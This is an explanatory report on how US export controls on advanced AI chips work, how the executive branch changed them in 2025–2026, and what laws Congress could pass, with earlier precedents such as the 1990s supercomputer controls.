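# Laws Congress could pass on US chip export controls: rules in statute, mandatory reporting and whistleblower channels

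## How US chip export controls work and who can change them

US export controls on chips require a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain advanced processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on the permits and enforces both. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Both cover "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. Weapons fall under a separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act (Fergusson and Kerr, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). The chips in dispute are mostly graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, which AI companies use to train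 and run their models.

The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949, and the president's authority over these exports comes from them. The usual reason for delegating is that officials can follow a fast-moving technology better than a legislature can. As a result, the limits on which chips China may buy are almost entirely in regulations, which an administration can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

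### What ECRA delegates

ECRA gives the president broad power. Under the law as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), the president "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one country.

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code then assigns the work to the secretary of commerce, who consults the secretaries of state, defense and energy. The secretary keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The secretary can also require licenses, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, create exceptions, and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

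Congress did add a statement of policy that the government is to use controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. Congress also described controls that several countries share as "most effective" and said the system should be predictable but flexible enough to meet new threats. These aims are in tension, so a president could cite the text to support either tightening or loosening chip controls. None of the sections that delegate authority names a chip or sets a performance threshold.

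ECRA is stricter on two other subjects. If the secretary of state has found that a country repeatedly supports terrorism, Congress must get at least 30 days' notice before Commerce licenses militarily significant goods for it. And the secretary of commerce must deny any application for work that would contribute materially to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. So ECRA already uses advance notice and compulsory refusal, which recent chip bills also rely on.

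### How BIS writes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and allow some time before the final rule takes effect. It also lets people challenge the rule in court. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from these requirements and from the act's provisions on court review. The president must still notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the EAR and explain why, but the committees can't veto the change.

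The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore turn a draft rule into law very quickly. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased license review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect three days before it appeared there. BIS invited comments on that rule, with a deadline one month after it took effect.

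### One application, step by step

A US company that wants to sell controlled AI chips to a foreign data center files an electronic license application, which includes a purchase order and states the total computing power of each item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a license for these chips will generally cover no more than the quantity on that order.

The timetable is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the EAR:

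1. Within 9 days of registering the application, BIS approves it, moves to deny it, returns it, or refers it to other agencies, chiefly Defense, State and Energy.
2. Each agency has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
3. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides within 14 days.
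4. A dissenting agency has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days.
5. The head of a dissenting agency then has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the secretary of commerce, which also votes within 11 days.
6. An agency that still dissents has 5 days to take the case to the president.

Those periods add up to 90 days, the limit the EAR set for resolving any application or sending it to the president. Applications can take longer because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information from the applicant, checks out a buyer through government channels or seeks assurances from a foreign government. BIS also describes the chair's 14 days as an average on its *Operating Committee (OC)* page.

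The EAR assign a review policy to each kind of export. Under a "presumption of denial" officials deny a license application unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. BIS can open or close a market by switching a product from one policy to the other, without changing the license requirement.

An applicant facing denial gets a written notice stating the legal basis, has 20 days to respond, and can appeal once the denial is final. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, concedes that companies hear the decision but not the concerns each agency raised.

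An approved license normally lasts four years and limits the quantity and dollar value of exports. It may carry conditions, such as requiring the buyer to file reports, and the exporter must give written notice of those conditions to everyone bound by them. If the applicant misstated a material fact, the license is void from the start.

In practice, processing has slowed from an average of 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a July 29, 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about a fifth below its 2019–2023 average. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the figures come from the agency's annual reports, and exporters with quite different politics also complain of delays. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026),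 an industry survey, found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies thought BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, also found longer reviews and less visibility into them.

Warren's letter calls the 90-day limit a statutory requirement, but its footnote cites the EAR. On timing, ECRA itself contains only a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that licensing should generally take 30 days (section 4815 of the U.S. Code). BIS could lengthen its own 90-day limit by publishing a rule.

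### Who can undo what

The same restriction on a chip can take any of four legal forms, some of which are likely to last much longer than others.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; the executive, if the text includes a waiver; nobody needs to act if it has an expiry date | Usually months or years |
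| Regulation | BIS | BIS, after notice to two committees; Congress, by statute | As soon as the day of publication |
| License condition | BIS, on the advice of the reviewing agencies | BIS | At once, without notice |
| Letter to one company | BIS | BIS, by another letter or a rule | At once, without publication |

ECRA lets BIS send a letter telling a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license for an export that would not otherwise require one. Officials can do this within days of learning about a new product, but the letter binds only the recipient. A competitor can keep selling a similar chip until it gets its own letter.

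BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and can order a shipment already on its way to turn back. If BIS later drops the license requirement for a product, the conditions on old licenses for it generally lapse too, without a separate decision to remove them.

### Measuring a chip

Chip controls need a number that separates restricted products from ordinary ones. The main one is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it, in the EAR entry for advanced chips, as

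TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. Manufacturers count it as two operations, hence the 2, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally just the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. A chip that works at several bit lengths gets whichever TPP is highest.

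The second measure is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area,

where the die area is in square millimeters and includes only logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. Its purpose is to catch small, efficient chips that stay under a limit on total power.

Take the H200. NVIDIA lists its speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. A footnote in the NVIDIA (2023) datasheet marks both as figures "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the nominal rate by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the speed without it, so both numbers have to be halved:

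- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 64 bits, the same chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of only 4,288. The highest value counts, so the H200's TPP is 15,832. Using the datasheet's 8-bit figure without halving it would give 31,664, which is above the 21,000 limit that BIS set in January 2026 for easier review.

The top category of controlled chips takes in any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which the H200 exceeds more than three times over. It also takes in chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density reaches 5.92. A lower category covers two bands beneath that:

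- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

So a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 would fall in the top category with a 300 mm² die (density 6.7), in the lower one with a 600 mm² die (3.3), and in neither with a 700 mm² die (2.9). Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, fall in neither category if their TPP is under 4,800.

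This two-part structure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced criteria that BIS had issued only a year earlier. Companies can design chips to fall just below any threshold. According to Khawam, Nvidia designed its H20 chip specifically to fall under the existing limits. BIS can revise its thresholds in a day to keep up with such designs, but only Congress could change thresholds written into law, which is probably the best argument against putting them there.

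### Buyers, countries and foreign-made chips

Export controls depend on the buyer as well as the chip's performance. The government restricts buyers mainly through the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. ECRA requires Commerce to keep such a list but lets the executive branch choose the names and stop adding new ones. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 but, according to Warren, none between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, but being on it does not by itself restrict exports.

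The important country category is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China but not Macau, so chip rules usually mention Macau separately. By default, license applications to export advanced chips to D:5 countries face a presumption of denial. The policy also covers facilities elsewhere that are owned by companies from those countries, so a data center in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company gets no easier treatment than one in Shanghai.

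Many of these chips never enter the United States, because American companies design them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. US controls reach them through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if its maker used specified US technology or equipment derived from that technology. In October 2022, BIS widened the version of the rule aimed at companies on the Entity List and created two new versions, according to the consultancy KPMG. The rule gives the US government leverage over factories in allied countries, whose governments may well disagree with it. Like the Entity List and D:5, the rule is part of the regulations, so BIS can narrow or widen it without Congress.

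### The defense bill as a vehicle

Congress has to pass a law to remove any of this from BIS's control. A bill would normally start in the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee, which have jurisdiction over dual-use exports, and most bills never reach a floor vote. To become law, a bill has to pass both chambers in identical words and get the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber has to vote to override a veto.

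Members of Congress try to attach other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) because Congress has passed this defense policy law every year for more than six decades, and an attached bill doesn't have to wait for its own floor vote. Each chamber's armed services committee drafts a version, and members add provisions in committee or on the floor. Negotiators then merge the House and Senate versions into one text, usually after consulting the committees responsible for each subject. Both chambers vote on that text as a whole. The president must also accept or reject all of it, and vetoing a defense bill over a few pages on chips would be politically difficult.

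ECRA itself became law this way, inside the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. But passage in one chamber is weak evidence that a provision will make it into the final bill. Khawam recounts that the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate but was left out of the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

### Three kinds of legislation

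Some bills would set limits in statute, so BIS could no longer relax them by rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do this for AI chips and the MATCH Act for chipmaking tools. These bills restrict the president's discretion most, and their waivers and expiry dates determine how much room they leave for bargaining with China or allies.

Other measures require reports without changing the export limits. One, which the president signed in August 2025, requires BIS to send Congress yearly data on license applications involving listed companies in arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that committee leaders could already get this information on request. Now they will receive it without asking, and Congress could use it in hearings or later bills. The Chip Security Act would require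 companies to tell the government when their chips are diverted.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations. The rewards are meant to get insiders to tell enforcement officials what they know, since insiders may learn where a shipment really went long before a government inspector does. The rewards would not change any license requirements.

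## What the executive branch did with chip rules in 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026 the Trump administration tightened chip controls, relaxed them and tightened them again, all without a vote in Congress. The bills to codify chip limits are largely a response to this period. The main steps were:

| Date | Change | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell its H20 chip in China | Notice to the company |
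| May 13, 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Press release and an order to staff |
| Summer 2025 | Officials allow H20 sales and expect 15% of the revenue | Individual licenses; no rule on the payment |
| September 29, 2025 | Entity List limits extend to majority-owned affiliates | Interim final rule |
| November 10, 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Final rule |
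| December 8, 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to China for a 25% payment | Announcement |
| January 15, 2026 | H200-class chips move to case-by-case review | Final rule |
| November 9, 2026 | BIS extends the affiliates suspension by two months | Final rule |
| November 19, 2026 | Overseas data centers serving Chinese companies need licenses | Interim final rule |

An interim final rule takes effect first and invites public comments afterwards.

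### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses worldwide for advanced AI chips. The rule treated 18 favored countries more lightly and limited how many chips many others could receive. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

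Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the requirements would have burdened American companies, and the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Neither reason involved talks with Beijing, and the older controls on China stayed in force.

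That day, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and BIS promised to formally repeal and replace it. The repeal and replacement came about eighteen months later. An agency can therefore neutralize a regulation without rewriting it. The executive branch could also decline to enforce a statute, but that would carry more legal and political risk.

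### The H20 and the 15% share

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip (Nvidia 2025).

The administration reversed itself within months. Nvidia said the government granted licenses for some Chinese customers in August, and that officials said they expected 15% of the revenue. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief (2025), the company said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology.

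When Nvidia made that filing, it had not shipped a single H20 under the new licenses, so there was no revenue to share. Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for something better.

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

The Entity List names particular organizations, so a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so sales to a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another require a license, as sales to its owners do. An exporter who knows that a customer has a listed owner but not how large the stake is must find out or apply for a license, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce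 Extended Two Months* (2026).

The rule lasted six weeks. Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30, and two days later the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. In return, Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. In late September Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce to January 10, 2027, but for about six weeks exporters had no official confirmation that the extension covered the affiliates rule. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised them to prepare for the rule's return. BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on November 5. The agency gave no substantive reason,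 as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) noted, and did not consider the public comments it had received on the original rule.

China took matching steps on November 9. It suspended its export controls on 16 US organizations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also suspended its measures against 11 US organizations on a separate blacklist for another two months.

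The affiliates rule is still in the EAR, and it comes back into force after January 10 unless BIS extends the suspension again. This makes it a convenient bargaining tool, since the administration can raise the pressure on Beijing by letting the suspension expire. Meanwhile, exporters have to keep investigating who owns their customers for a rule that may never return.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

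On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government (JD Supra (2026)). The decision followed the meeting with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

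The January 2026 rule then put this into the EAR. It applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, under 6,500 gigabytes per second. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to certify, among other things, that:

- the exports will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them
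- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to US customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of each shipment in the United States before export

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. While the chips are in the United States, the laboratory can test them and the government can collect the 25% as an import tariff.

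Critics doubted that the conditions would hold. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. The 50% cap is also loose. Khawam estimates that it would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

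BIS had approved nearly that many by May 2026, but far fewer seem to have reached China. Beijing restricted imports, and in November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese import approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

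### Is a share of export revenue legal?

The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." ECRA also bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The 15% share of H20 revenue is hard to reconcile with either provision.

The administration could argue that the payment is not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it, but that argument is weak if the company could not get a license without paying. The payment also does not look like a charge for services. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because shippers paid according to the value of their cargo, which had little to do with the services they used. A percentage of chip revenue likewise depends on the value of the sales, not on services the government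 provides. Nvidia warned investors that any request for a share of revenue "may subject us to litigation".

The 25% payment on the H200 has a firmer legal basis. It is a tariff under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, and the constitutional ban covers only taxes on exports. Critics have questioned its legality too, and their best argument is probably that it is in effect an export tax. The tariff broadly exempts chips that serve US data centers, start-ups and consumers, as JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes, while the January rule requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States and pay the tariff. Defenders can reply that a duty on goods entering the country is an import duty, wherever the goods go next.

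A court can settle this only if someone with standing sues. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest claim of harm, but they want the licenses, so they have little reason to bring a case.

The payments raise a policy problem even if they are lawful. Once the Treasury earns money from each sale, officials have a financial reason to approve exports they might otherwise refuse on security grounds.

### The November 2026 data center rule

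A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country. Since 2023, BIS had required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said clearly whether renting computing power counted (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

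On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to close that gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832. Data centers that share work count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings.

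The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license, and data centers already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts.

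Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule took effect four days after its release, but the decision to issue it took months. Bessent pushed for action, while Trump's efforts to win over Xi and advisers who opposed a trade war with Beijing slowed it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also held up a crackdown on suspected diversion that Trump had approved three times. Unusually, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National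 Security Council wrote the data center rule.

A scandal at Nvidia may have determined when the new rule came out. Huang resigned that month after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of spying for China, and returned 11 days later. Beijing rejects that account. The woman worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy drove the rule (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced AI chips*). If Doshi is right, officials used their discretion to respond quickly to the scandal, but had not done so for the rental market, which had been growing for years.

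The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which implied that it did not already have that power (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). BIS now maintains that the restriction has applied since 2023. A data center operator facing a penalty could use that history to argue that Congress never gave BIS this authority. A new statute would strengthen the executive branch's legal position on this point.

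### The administration's case for discretion

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, set out the main argument for selling chips to China. He said that if the United States refuses to sell, Chinese developers will buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which will use the money to improve, while American companies lose the revenue. In his view, selling older American chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on a supply that Washington can cut off.

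This policy needs a limit that changes over time, because a chip that is too advanced to sell one year may be ordinary two years later. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Kessler's statement on the January rule: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." Trump's reasons were American jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers.

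The administration also denies that flexibility means lax controls. It still bans the sale to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. A BIS spokesperson said the January rule added significant security requirements for applicants. After the data center rule came out, Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed (Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)).

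Sacks's argument for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips works only if those companies can buy them, and Beijing held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200. By mid-January 2026, Sacks himself had said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants a complete ban on AI chip exports to China, thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because Chinese companies are short of computing power. Even if he is right, the offer of the H20 seems mainly to have encouraged Beijing to hold out for better chips.

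### What the United States got in return

In the clearest trade, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended restrictions on rare earths, each of which had hurt the other side. The arrangement lasted a year and was then extended. This is good evidence that a government can trade export rules for something of value. But the affiliates rule determines which companies count as listed and does not limit how powerful a chip China can buy.

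A Chinese concession in return for the H20 or the H200 is much harder to find. Reuters describes the H200 licenses as part of an agreement between the two governments, but the only return it mentions is the 25% tariff. That would come to $600 million on the full $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter, or less if customs valued the chips below their sale price.

The administration also made concessions by not acting. Reuters reported in June 2026 that officials had held off adding DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List (The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*). It is unclear what, if anything, the United States got in return. Trump's meetings with Xi produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, new channels for trade talks and an agreement to communicate better about AI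 risks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Restraint on chips may have helped, but nobody has shown that these results depended on it.

The data center rule partly tested whether the truce required leniency on chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But a week later, the ministry extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. A Chinese airline subsidiary also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

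The truce held for at least the first few weeks after the United States tightened a major control. Beijing may be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

Beijing also has reason to bargain when a few officials can change the rules at their discretion. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued after the November summit that China needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team to prevent further controls (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). That strategy would be less useful against limits that only Congress could lift.

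## Earlier laws that fixed technology controls: computers, satellites and Huawei

Congress has taken decisions about technology exports away from the executive branch at least three times since the Cold War, each time in the annual defense act. In 1997 it set a computer speed threshold for export controls. In 1998 it reclassified commercial satellites as munitions. In 2019 it set conditions for removing Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from the Entity List. These laws gave presidents very different amounts of discretion, which affected how well each law worked over time.

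### Computers: a limit the president could raise

In the 1990s the government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, this was a calculated peak speed, not a measured one. A 1996 Commerce rule sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in Tier 3. For sales to those countries, exporters needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if it was civilian. For computers between those limits, exporters decided for themselves whether the buyer was military or civilian. Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

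Exporters did not always judge well. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount both cases in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report. Congress responded in the NDAA for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on November 18, 1997, after twice threatening a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

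The law required a review of some computer sales but didn't ban any. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the government's arms control agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within 10 days, the company needed a license; otherwise it could ship. Commerce then had to check each computer at its destination and report the results to Congress every year.

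The president could raise the 2,000 limit by sending four congressional committees a report on whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the faster computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. The new limit took effect after 180 days, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. Congress got no vote on the change, so it could stop an increase only by passing another law.

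The list of countries was harder to change. The president could remove a country after 120 days' notice, but not China or Russia, because they were nuclear-weapon states outside NATO. India and Pakistan also had to stay on the list because they had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress had therefore fixed the most important destinations and the unit of measurement, and left the number to the president.

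Presidents often used that power. The table's last column divides each limit by the rating of a typical new desktop computer in 2004, which McLoughlin and Fergusson put at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

| Took effect | Limit for Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Wait after the president's report | Limit as a multiple of a 2004 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 | None; set in the statute | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| February 2000 | 6,500 | About six months | 0.5 to 1.1 |
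| August 2000 | 12,500 | About six months | 1 to 2 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | 60 days | 7 to 14 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | About two months | 16 to 32 |

If the statute had contained only a fixed number, by 2004 an exporter would have had to notify Commerce and wait up to 10 days for objections before sending an ordinary office computer to Beijing.

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over four years. Chipmakers were then doubling processor speeds every 18 months to two years, which would explain only a four- to eightfold increase. Most of the rise must have come from a decision to stop controlling larger machines built from many ordinary processors. The last increase fits this explanation. The Bush administration set the limit at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, while a single Itanium rated 6,500.

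The original wait was too long for the market. Clinton reported a notice level in the late summer of 2000, but it took effect only on February 28, 2001, according to Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). By then he had reported a higher level under the shortened wait. The higher level replaced the first on March 20, after the first had been in effect for 20 days, according to Commerce's notice *High Performance Computer Export*.

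### What the notices and checks achieved

Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, had predicted that the 10-day notices would cause a bureaucratic logjam. The Wisconsin Project, a group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, replied in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week.

GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, from September 1999, counted 938 proposed exports and found that agencies had let most of them go ahead. The total averages about 11 a week, even when spread over the whole period since the Bureau of Export Administration (1998), as BIS was then called, issued its rule on notifying the government of such exports. If the agencies seldom objected, most of the notices probably gave the government information and little else. Machines that had been rare when Congress drafted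 the law were common two years later.

The checks went worse. GAO found that Commerce had carried out 104 of the 390 the law required. One reason was a drafting mistake that let the president raise the limit for notices but not the limit for checks, which stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, complained that his staff would have to keep visiting machines above that limit "in perpetuity". Congress tied the two limits together in October 1999, but a Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 checks were still outstanding, some for computers now too slow to be worth controlling.

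Another reason was that inspectors need the host country's consent, even when a statute orders Commerce to inspect every computer. China allowed no such checks until 1998, and the same official testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines.

### GAO on the measure itself

GAO criticized both how presidents justified each increase and the unit used to set the limits. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* (November 1999) found that Clinton's first report to Congress did not fully meet the statute's requirements. In May 2000 testimony, published as *Export Controls*, GAO said the executive branch had not clearly explained which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. Officials mostly asked whether computers of a given speed were already widely available, and no law or regulation defined "widely available". Congress had obtained a waiting period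 and a written justification, but the justification left out much of what Congress had asked for, and the increases took effect.

GAO's second, more basic criticism, in *Export Controls* (December 2000), was that the whole system was ineffective because it rated individual machines. A buyer could link many computers below the limit into a cluster more powerful than anything the rules allowed. GAO also considered MTOPS outdated, since the rating ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors.

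Two other reviews in 2001, by the think tank CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended dropping MTOPS. The board favored controlling software instead, while CSIS thought no single number could measure a system's performance and wanted to end the controls on computers. Defenders of MTOPS usually argued that everyone could apply it to any machine, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

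Stanford researchers had concluded in a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for controls. Congress wrote MTOPS into law two years later. The lesson applies fairly directly to chips, because TPP also rates one processor at a time, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would put similar processing-power limits back into statute.

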